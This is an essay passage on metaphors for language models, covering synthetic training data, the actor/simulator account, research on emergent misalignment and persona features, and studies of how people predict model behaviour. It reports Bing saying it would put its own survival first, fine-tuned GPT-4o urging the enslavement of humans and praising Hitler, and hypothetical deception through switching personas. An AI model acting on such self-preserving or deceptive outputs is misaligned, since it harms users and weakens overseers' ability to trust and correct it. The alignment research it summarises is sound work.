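The prediction failed for later models. The philosopher Henry Shevlin writes in *Contra Chiang on machine consciousness* (2026) that within a couple of years developers of the leading models were routinely training on model-generated text. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the company that prepared the training data for one large model generated more than 8 trillion *tokens* (words or parts of words), of which about 6.5 trillion were rephrased web pages, 1 trillion were text in various languages and 0.8 trillion were computer code.

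Other researchers now study how to produce such text and how much of it to use. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares ways to rephrase web pages, because the supply of web text is limited, and describes a 486-billion-token dataset that resulted. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares models trained on natural text, generated text, and mixtures in which one-third or two-thirds of the text is generated. Many developers have been more cautious than Arcee. According to *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025), successful projects have typically kept generated text below 20% of the total, checked its quality and used plenty of other data.

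Rephrasing differs from copying a copy because the model works from the original page. Chiang considered restating information in different words the acceptable kind of blurriness. He thought such text would mainly appeal to content mills, but it turned out to be useful for training.

Checking makes an even bigger difference. A model might solve a certain kind of problem in 20% of its attempts. If developers let it try each problem 20 times and keep only the solutions that pass a test, they will have at least one correct solution for about 99% of the problems (1 − 0.8²⁰), as long as the attempts are independent. The next model then learns from text that is much better than the first model's usual output, because of a selection step that the photocopier analogy leaves out.

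So solutions that a computer can check have met Chiang's condition for dropping the analogy. Ordinary prose is harder to judge, because developers usually mix generated text with text written by people. But Chiang also suggested judging a model by whether a company is willing to train on its output, and many companies now are.

### Orange juice and a librarian

Some critics objected to the metaphor as soon as the essay came out. *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023) argues that a JPEG is meant to recreate one particular picture, whereas a chatbot doesn't need to recreate a particular Wikipedia article, because the existing text is just one of many good ways to write it. The post compares training to making orange juice concentrate, with the randomness in what people happened to write removed like water from juice. The chatbot then adds new randomness when it answers.

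A reader made a reasonable defense of Chiang's metaphor, replying that the original is the knowledge on the web, not the exact words. On this reading, rewording the original isn't an error, but a false statement still is.

*Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?* accepts that training is lossy compression but argues that a language model would be useless without the loss, whereas in a photograph we want as little of it as possible. Any mismatch with the training text means that the model gives some probability to sentences nobody has written. Some of those sentences are false, and others are good answers to new questions.

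Shevlin objects that a JPEG is static, so people who relied on the metaphor were badly placed to foresee models that reason and find new proofs. The objection holds for JPEGs but not for compression in general, because a compressed file can contain a program, such as the calculator in Chiang's own example.

Chiang still defended the metaphor two years later. In *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, an interview by Crockett (2025), he described language models as a "low-resolution version of the internet" and said they don't become capable of actual reasoning. He added that giving an unreliable program a calculator or a search engine doesn't make the program reliable. His remark about reasoning is difficult to reconcile with the mathematical proofs of 2026, unless reasoning requires more than reaching correct conclusions about new problems.

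A few months after that interview, Chiang offered another analogy in *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention* (Erickson, 2025). Somebody types an idea for a book into a kiosk, and a hidden librarian finds the closest existing book and changes all the names in it. He acknowledged that language models may not stay so close to their sources. He used the analogy to argue that the person at the kiosk isn't the author of the book, a claim that doesn't depend on what the models can do.

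## The language model as an actor playing a role

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over the user's. Three months later, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) suggested in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that the chatbot was playing a part familiar from the many stories in which AI systems turn on people to protect themselves.

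### Actor, script and character

A language model trained only to predict text will continue any text it gets. To make a chatbot, developers can put a short description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue in front of the user's message, like the opening of a play. The most plausible continuation is what that assistant would say next.

| Theater | Chatbot |
|---|---|
| Actor | The language model |
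| Character | The assistant that users talk to |
| Script so far | The developers' description and the conversation |
| Parts the actor knows | People and characters in the training text |

The conversation soon becomes longer than the opening description of the chatbot's role, so users can lead the chatbot into one that its developers never intended. Even if the chatbot is only playing a swindler, someone who sends it money loses real money.

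Shanahan and colleagues admit that "actor" isn't quite right, because actors study a character in advance. A language model is more like an improviser, who works out the character while performing. They therefore also call the model a *simulator*, an idea they credit to a 2022 essay by a writer known as janus. A simulator can produce any number of characters, much as the same laws of physics govern both kind people and cruel ones. During a conversation, many characters fit the text so far, and each new word rules some of them out. On this view, Bing's remark reflects the character in that conversation and not any wishes of the model's own, because a simulator has none.

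### Twenty questions

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. A person would choose the object first and stick to it. According to Shanahan and colleagues, a chatbot doesn't choose an object and only gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If you give up and ask what the object was, it will name an object that fits its answers. If you regenerate that reply, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits.

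Suppose three objects fit all the answers so far, and the model gives "kettle" a probability of 50%, "spoon" 30% and "plate" 20%. Two separate attempts at the final reply will name the same object 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). A person who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one every time.

This prediction could have failed, because a model that settled on an object at the start of the game would not change its final answer. Claude planned ahead in this way in the rhyming experiment, where it settled on "rabbit" before it wrote the line. But the prediction follows only if people picture the actor as an improviser. Someone who pictures an actor with a prepared part would expect the same object each time. The example favors the simulator over a humanlike mind but not over "autocomplete", which also suggests that the answer will vary.

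Shanahan and colleagues mention one exception, which is that a chatbot could write down its object in notes that the user can't see. Many current models write hidden reasoning steps before they answer. If those notes stay in place, the simulator account predicts that the chatbot will give the same object every time.

Repeating a question can also help to show why a model's answer is false. A model that finished training before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may answer that France are the champions, and it will give the same answer each time. If it is making something up, its answers will vary widely. A model playing a dishonest car dealer may be consistent within one conversation, but it has to tell different lies to buyers who know different things. It will lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. One person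 can detect the lies by posing as both buyers and comparing the answers.

### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

A harder test of the role-play account came in February 2025, when Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues described *emergent misalignment*. An AI system is misaligned when its behavior conflicts with human values and goals. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the researchers collected 6,000 requests for computer code, each with an answer that contained an unlabeled security flaw. They then trained GPT-4o further on these examples and asked it questions unrelated to code.

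When asked for philosophical thoughts, the model wrote that AI should enslave humans. It named Hitler as an inspiring historical figure and suggested dangerous activities to someone who was bored. It gave answers like these 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never gave such answers.

The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes two comparisons that help to show what caused the change. A model trained on secure answers to the same requests behaved normally. So did a model trained on the same insecure answers in examples where the user had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change, and it also mattered whether the answers betrayed the user.

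Before publishing, the researchers also asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results were. The respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

### Did the role-play account predict this?

In hindsight, the result is easy to explain as a change of character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all at Anthropic, do so in *The Persona Selection Model* by asking what sort of character would give each answer in the training data. Their *persona selection model* is a more detailed version of the role-play account. In their account, a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, in early training, and later training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. Someone who secretly puts security flaws into other people's code is probably not a competent, ethical assistant, so training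 on such code makes the model treat the Assistant as a worse character.

This explanation leaves open whether the model will become hostile or sloppy, because that depends on how often we assume careless programmers leave flaws. Suppose the model initially assigns a careless programmer 19 times the probability of a malicious one. If careless programmers leave a flaw in 30% of their answers and malicious ones in 90%, each flawed answer triples the odds of malice. After five flawed answers, the malicious programmer is about 13 times as likely as the careless one (3⁵/19). But if careless programmers also leave flaws in 90% of their answers, the flawed answers don't change the odds, and we should expect the model to become sloppy rather than hostile.

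The same reasoning explains why teaching examples did no harm. An honest assistant would write insecure code on request as readily as a malicious one, so the code is no evidence of malice. Other researchers have since used this to prevent the effect by adding such requests to the training data, a method called *inoculation prompting*. (Training doesn't literally perform this calculation. Marks and colleagues discuss the view that it amounts to such updating, and consider it somewhat too strong.)

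Scored the same way as "autocomplete", the role-play account gets little credit for predicting emergent misalignment. Shanahan and colleagues write mostly about models before this kind of further training, and they say its effect on the metaphor is unclear. Betley's team found the result by accident. AI safety researchers were still surprised by it when the team asked for their opinions, although the simulator essay had been public for more than two years.

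The account may still deserve some credit for making the result less surprising than rival accounts did. If people who thought in terms of characters would have given the result a 5% chance and everyone else 1%, it would multiply the odds in favor of the account by five. But nobody recorded such estimates, and they are easy to overstate in hindsight.

### Villains inside the model

Researchers have also looked inside models for anything that corresponds to a character. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into 2.1 million simpler patterns, called features. They compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice, picked out 1,000 features that had become more active, and strengthened each one in the original model to see how its behavior changed.

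Of the ten features that most affected misalignment, the strongest responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text. The researchers called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character. Weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better. Several of the other features concern sarcasm, so some of the misaligned models may have been playing a sarcastic character as much as an evil one.

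This is better evidence for the role-play account than the original experiment, because training could easily have created new patterns that had nothing to do with characters in stories. Labeling a feature still requires some interpretation, since one that responds to villains' speech might represent the villain or only the nasty tone.

The feature also helped predict misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good ones, the feature became more active once 5% of the data was bad, while the model still scored zero on their misalignment test. The bad behavior appeared only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

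Findings from other models mostly agree. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks and colleagues describe a 2025 study co-written by Lindsey that found similar directions in models' internal activity for traits such as "evil" and "sycophancy". Both training data and instructions could shift a model along these directions. Another study found an "Assistant axis" that separates assistant-like behavior from other characters. The axis was already present before the training that turns a model into a chatbot, when it seemed to represent helpful human characters.

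In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after training on bad advice. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

But one of their results does not fit this account well. They searched a million web pages for text that activates these features and found stories about villains and domination. Training on those pages did not reliably make models misaligned, while training on AI-written questions and answers based on the same material did. A defender of the account can reasonably reply that a story about a villain is no evidence that the Assistant is one. But if so, "models learn from the characters they read about" is too simple to predict which texts will change them.

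### Predictions made in advance

Marks and colleagues' essay is more useful as a test than the earlier explanations because it also contains predictions about cases they had not yet observed. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to keep its instructions secret. It could train the chatbot to deny knowing of any instructions, or to say that it can't reveal them. Both answers keep the secret, but the first is a lie. Marks and colleagues predict that training on the lie will make the Assistant more willing to lie in general.

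If training only teaches a model specific responses, no such spread should occur. An experiment could compare the two views by training two copies of a model, one on each answer, and then testing both for honesty on unrelated subjects.

They also expect dangerous behavior in AI systems to have familiar causes, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, rather than drives that no human has. This expectation would be harder to test, since people can find a familiar motive in almost any behavior.

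Their third prediction is that stories about admirable AI systems in the training text will produce better-behaved assistants. They cite a 2026 study that found this effect, and also that more descriptions of badly behaved AI made assistants behave worse. The study supports the account, but its results were already available when they wrote, so the prediction doesn't count as a successful forecast.

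### A character for every behavior

A polite chatbot can be described as playing a polite character, and one that makes threats as playing a threatening character. If the character is chosen only after the behavior is seen, the actor analogy can fit any behavior, so it doesn't help predict what the chatbot will do.

Marks and colleagues reply that behavior unlike that of any real or fictional character would count against their view, and they discuss some possible examples. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered "No", and then corrected itself. People rarely do this. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model was combining two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, one in which it says no to simple arithmetic questions because they look like tricks, and one in which it knows arithmetic. A model also can't give a character abilities that the model lacks,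 just as an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water can't write a character who does. They attribute other strange mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in a word, to this limit.

Each explanation is plausible, but if humanlike behavior supports the account and other behavior shows only that the model is a poor actor, hardly any behavior can count against the account. One remedy is to test the model's ability outside the role. If a model counts letters correctly when it continues a textbook but not when it speaks as the Assistant, lack of ability can't explain its mistakes as the Assistant.

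Another of their examples shows how flexible the account is. A user promises to flip a coin and, depending on the result, to ask for help with either a dice problem or a plan to poison a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the *user's* text by saying how the coin landed. It wrote "heads", which meant the dice problem, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In a larger set of such cases, the model before chatbot training treated the two outcomes as about equally likely, as a pure simulator should.

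Marks and colleagues accept that this counts against the purest version of the view, and they list three possible explanations. The model itself may have preferences, it may be telling a story in which things go the Assistant's way, or the Assistant's traits may leak into other characters. We can't tell from the coin which is right, because all three fit.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested the idea of a generally evil character more directly. They measured how similar each of 822 questions was to the bad training examples by comparing the activity each produced in the model before the extra training. The less similar a question was, the less malicious the answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between dissimilarity and maliciousness across 12 combinations of models and training data. When they instead instructed four models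 to act evil, the average correlation was only −0.08, though it ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another.

So training on insecure code doesn't have the same effect as telling a model to play a villain. Rewriting the training data from advice to code, or from code to advice, reduced misalignment by about half on average, even though the content stayed the same.

These correlations overstate how well anyone could predict a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 similar questions and reported the part of each model where the pattern was clearest. Defenders of role play can also say that a model may play several characters at once, and that questions resembling the bad examples bring out the worst one. That would fit the data, but they would need something like Li and colleagues' measure of similarity to predict which questions those are, because the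 metaphor doesn't provide one.

There is also probably no single "evil" behavior to explain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can behave badly in very different ways, and that the rate depends on the questions and how researchers grade the answers. Wang and colleagues had also found that models trained on code more often expressed a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice.

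Even the speed of recovery is uncertain. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misalignment with only 120 examples of secure code, as one might expect if the old character were still available. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first also found almost immediate recovery, but traced most of the recovery to differences in the length of the training answers.

### When training rewards results

The role-play account originally described models trained only to predict text. Reinforcement learning rewards successful answers, whether or not any character in the training text would have given them. Shanahan and colleagues warned that the distinction between the simulator and its characters might start to break down when models are trained this way.

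Marks and colleagues describe how a language model could deceive users without any of its characters lying. Suppose a model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers reward it for being well informed but also for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice as a liar, or it could learn to switch to Bob, who really doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, studying the characters' honesty would not reveal the deception.

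There is some evidence that language models still play characters after reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect answers, without showing it examples to imitate, and it became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes referred to itself as something other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy" persona. The researchers suggest that the rewards could have this effect, despite carrying little information, because the model already had a representation of bad behavior to draw on.

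But this was a small amount of extra training compared with what developers now do. Game-playing programs have learned to pursue goals through reinforcement learning alone, with no human characters to copy, so the same could in principle happen inside a language model. Marks and colleagues expect that much more reinforcement learning will give this more opportunity to happen. They add that developers substantially increased this training in 2025, and that their account did not seem to them to become less useful. This is an impression rather than a measurement, and they already found the account useful.

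### Playing a mathematician

An actor can play a mathematician without being able to prove anything. Likewise, we can't tell how capable a model is from the role-play account. The account applies equally well to GPT-2, which couldn't reliably add three and five, and to the models that refuted the exponential time hypothesis.

Marks and colleagues accept this limit. Their account is meant to predict what the Assistant will try to do, and the model's abilities determine whether it succeeds. The account doesn't even predict which models will pick up a bad character. According to Quanta Magazine, GPT-3.5 Turbo became misaligned less often than GPT-4o after the same training on insecure code, and GPT-4o mini did so only when the researchers asked it for code. Based on the experiments, Evans suggested that larger models might be more vulnerable, which nobody could have worked out from the idea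 of an actor.

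## Can people predict what a language model will do?

Emergent misalignment surprised the AI safety researchers who rated it, but we can't judge from one surprise how well people usually predict what AI systems do. Several studies have measured this by comparing many predictions with a model's behavior. Most used models that are now years old, so their scores don't show how well people predict current models, though people may still make the same mistakes.

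### Betting on GPT-4

For *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (2023), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini built a game of 28 questions. Players see a task, such as finding the best move in tic-tac-toe, and give the probability that GPT-4 will get it right. Carlini suspected that most people who speak confidently about language models' abilities don't know what current models can do.

The game scores each prediction by its *log loss*, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability the player gave to what actually happened. Lower is better:

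| Probability given to what happened | Loss |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.001 |
| 90% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 2.30 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 |

Someone who answers 50% every time gets a loss of 0.69 without knowing anything about GPT-4. A results page on Carlini's site gives one player's loss on each question and the average loss of the other players. Over the whole game, the other players averaged 1.40, about twice the loss from always answering 50%. Their average was below 0.69 on only two questions, one about the capital of France and the other an integration by parts problem.

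A few very confident players could account for the high average, so it doesn't show that most players did worse than the constant guess. A miss at 99.9% adds as much loss as ten guesses of 50%. For example, the player on the results page was 99.9% sure of 13 answers and wrong about three of them. Those three misses made up 60% of the player's total loss, and the player's average loss was 1.23. Keeping every guess between 10% and 90% would have reduced that average to 0.78, which is still worse than guessing 50% throughout.

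GPT-4's results on these questions may also have been unusually hard to predict. Carlini invites players to send in questions that reveal surprising abilities or weaknesses, and if the original 28 were like that, even a well-informed player would have had trouble. The game uses GPT-4 as it was at launch, and Carlini warns that later models probably behave very differently.

### From one answer to the next

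People who use a chatbot see it answer a few questions and then decide what else to trust it with. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make that decision. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly. Then they saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

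For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would lead people to change it. BERT's predictions suggest that people are more likely to change their estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one, with average predicted chances of 46% and 32%.

The inferences people make about a model's abilities would often be sensible if the model were a person. Someone who can work out an economic quantity can presumably do arithmetic, but Llama-2, a model from Meta, got an economics question right and then failed a basic arithmetic problem. It also correctly answered a puzzle about soccer players swapping positions, but got another with almost the same wording wrong.

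Such gaps can make a stronger model worse to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models:

| | Arithmetic | Single-variable calculus | Multivariable calculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Stronger model | Right | Wrong | Right |

Suppose a user has 100 questions of each kind. The user sees that the weaker model can only do arithmetic, gives it the 100 arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. The stronger model can do multivariable calculus, so the user assumes it can do the easier kind too, gives it all 300 questions and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the user is better off with the weaker model.

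To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them on how well people's expectations matched their answers. A model scores well if people expect its right answers and doubt its wrong ones. The wrong answers count for more when mistakes are costly and the user has to be very sure before relying on the model. Three of the models scored as follows:

| How sure the user must be | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
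|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models in the first column and worst in the last, but the differences in the last column are tiny. Almost all the weight there is on wrong answers, so the scores mean that people gave GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong, and Alpaca 61%. These percentages are also BERT's estimates of what people expected, and the people surveyed didn't know which model they were judging. The study gives good reason to think a stronger model can be worse to use, but only weak evidence that GPT-4 was. No one seems to have published a repeat with current models.

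### Longer explanations, more confidence

People also have to judge whether a model's answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was correct. Most of the answers came with an explanation. Most participants lacked the expertise to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, so they had to rely on the model's wording.

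The researchers measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones by taking one of each at random and checking how often people had rated the right one as more likely to be correct. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment would score 1. People who read the models' usual explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities for the same answers scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

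In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The longest had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest contained no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which answers were right. They scored 0.54 with the longest explanations and 0.57 with the shortest.

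This resembles the experiments in which padding made explanations of psychological findings more satisfying. In this case, though, the extra words were the model's reasons, which could have helped people spot a mistake but didn't.

The model's wording helped people more than the reasons it gave. When the researchers kept only the cases in which phrases like "I am not sure" matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because suspecting that an answer is wrong doesn't reveal the right one.

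### Explaining a loan decision

None of these studies asked people how well they understood the AI system. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) asked this in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, adapting the procedure that Rozenblit and Keil had used to ask about zips and toilets. Their system was a program that estimates the risk that a borrower will miss a payment, not a language model. It combines the votes of 100 decision trees, which makes it hard to follow directly.

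The explanations started from the average risk of 32% and showed how much each fact about an applicant raised or lowered it. For one applicant, having three or more dependents lowered the risk by 7 percentage points. Added to the average, these amounts give the program's estimate for that applicant. But the same fact can matter more or less for another applicant, because the program considers facts in combination. Someone who has seen a few explanations may therefore wrongly think they know the program's general rules.

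Forty people took part with a researcher present, and 107 took part online. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points:

| After ... | With a researcher | Online |
|---|---|---|
| seeing only the program's estimates | Not asked | 4.33 |
| exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| writing down how the program works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| predicting its estimates for new applicants | 4.10 | 4.63 |
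| learning how many predictions were right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. On six, people chose among five ranges of risk, and on the other two they picked the riskiest or safest of three applicants. Guessing would get about 1.9 right (6/5 + 2/3). The first group averaged 2.85 and the second 2.66, so after studying the explanations they got about one more question right than by guessing. Yet before the test, their ratings of their own understanding were mostly above 4, and Chromik and colleagues had told them that a 4 meant understanding which facts matter more than others.

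Writing an explanation lowered the ratings only when a researcher was present. The online group spent less than half as long exploring the explanations, and their ratings barely changed until they saw their test results, when they dropped. Anyone who learns that they got most of a test wrong has a good reason to lower their rating, so this drop isn't quite the illusion found with zips.

The study also didn't give the test to anyone who had seen only the program's estimates, so we know that ratings rose when people got the explanations, but not whether their ability to predict the program rose too.

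### Pork belly in Casablanca

Language models can explain their answers in words, and a good explanation should help a reader predict how the model will answer related questions. Researchers call this *counterfactual simulatability*. ("Counterfactual" refers to the changed question, and "simulating" the model means predicting its answer.) Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give this example:

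1. Somebody asks GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca.
2. GPT-4 answers yes. It explains that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork, and that bacon is pork.
3. A reader of this explanation has to predict GPT-4's answer to a new question, whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca.
4. The reader predicts yes, because pork belly is pork too.
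5. GPT-4 answers no.

The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it misled the reader about GPT-4. Across many yes-or-no questions of this kind, readers' predictions were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The 80% figure includes only the questions that the explanation seemed to settle.

People also rated how plausible the explanations were. Among explanations of the same answer, the correlation between plausibility and correct predictions was practically zero (0.012). Disagreement between the raters can't account for this, because their ratings correlated with each other at about 0.39. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to give explanations people like may not make the models easier to predict.

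The 80% figure doesn't show that the explanations helped. A reader who knows that pork is hard to find in Morocco might make the same predictions without reading any explanation. Later studies therefore ask for two predictions, as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes. The predictor makes the first after seeing the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and the second after also seeing the explanation.

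Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran this test with 28 people and explanations by GPT-4:

| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence (out of 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Confidence rose by more than a point, while accuracy rose by 2 percentage points, or around 15 more correct predictions out of 700. A gain that small could easily be chance. Of the experiments on language models here, this one comes closest to showing that people's feeling of understanding can rise without their ability to predict improving. But part of the extra confidence may come from considering a question for the second time. The experiment had no group that answered twice without seeing an explanation, which would have shown how much.

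The participants' written reasons suggest when explanations help. One participant used an explanation that mentioned programs providing free or cheap school lunches to eligible students to predict the model's answer about whether students are guaranteed lunch. Another explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth present this as an example of a persuasive detail that led people to abandon a correct prediction, even though it didn't determine the model's answer.

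People had the most trouble when the new question changed an assumption behind the old one, for example by replacing a king with a president. They predicted 36% of these answers correctly without the explanation and 40% with it, both below the 50% expected from flipping a coin.

### Explanations by newer models

In the largest recheck, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the leading models at the start of 2026. The changed questions came from real data and differed from the originals by at most two details, such as the patient's age and blood pressure.

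The predictors were five other language models instead of people. Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement each model's explanations delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the explanations have cut their errors by a third, a gain of 33%. Across the 18 models, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations helped most with diabetes, where the average gain was 43%, and least with moral dilemmas, where it was 6%.

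A model's explanation of its choice can mislead. In one dilemma, a self-driving car will kill four men if it goes straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which again killed the four men. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, left all five predictors with the wrong answer.

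Most of the benefit of the explanations came from reasons that another model could supply. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the Claude models, the gain fell only from 30.2% to 28.0%, and the largest fall in any model family was about 4 points. The models' own explanations were still consistently better, which suggests that they contain some information about how the models decide.

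We can't assume that people would gain as much. When Hong and Roth gave their test to language models, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for the stronger model and 30 for the weaker, compared with 2 for people. The models could apparently decline to guess, so the figures are hard to compare directly, but their predictions also agreed with people's only about 60% of the time. The new results therefore show that recent models' explanations contain usable information, but it is still unclear whether people use it, because Hong and Roth's participants were predicting GPT-4.

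*Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes training models to give explanations that make them easier to predict. It points out that even a bad rule can be a useful explanation. Suppose a model accurately reports that it refuses every request containing the word "bomb" and no others. This policy blocks harmless history questions and allows dangerous requests that avoid the word, but anyone who reads the report can predict both mistakes.

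### Nobody seems to have tested the metaphors

In all of these experiments, people saw a model's answers or explanations. No published experiment seems to have given people a metaphor for a language model, such as "autocomplete" or "an actor", and then scored their predictions of what the model does.

The closest study is *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020). Participants planned a trip with what they believed was an AI system, but a person was secretly writing the replies. Some first saw one of four metaphors for the system, and others saw none. The researchers asked how competent and warm they expected the system to be, and later how usable it was and whether they would want to adopt it or cooperate with it. These questions measure people's impressions and have no right answers, so they can't be used to score predictions.

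The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could give one group the autocomplete metaphor, another the actor metaphor, a third a plain explanation of the same length, and a fourth no explanation. Participants would rate their understanding and then give probabilities for a newly released model's behavior. Their predictions would be scored by log loss, with a baseline of 0.69, the score for answering 50% to every yes-or-no question. If people reason from the metaphors, the autocomplete group should do better on questions about ciphers with improbable answers, and the actor group on questions about the effects of training a model on insecure code.
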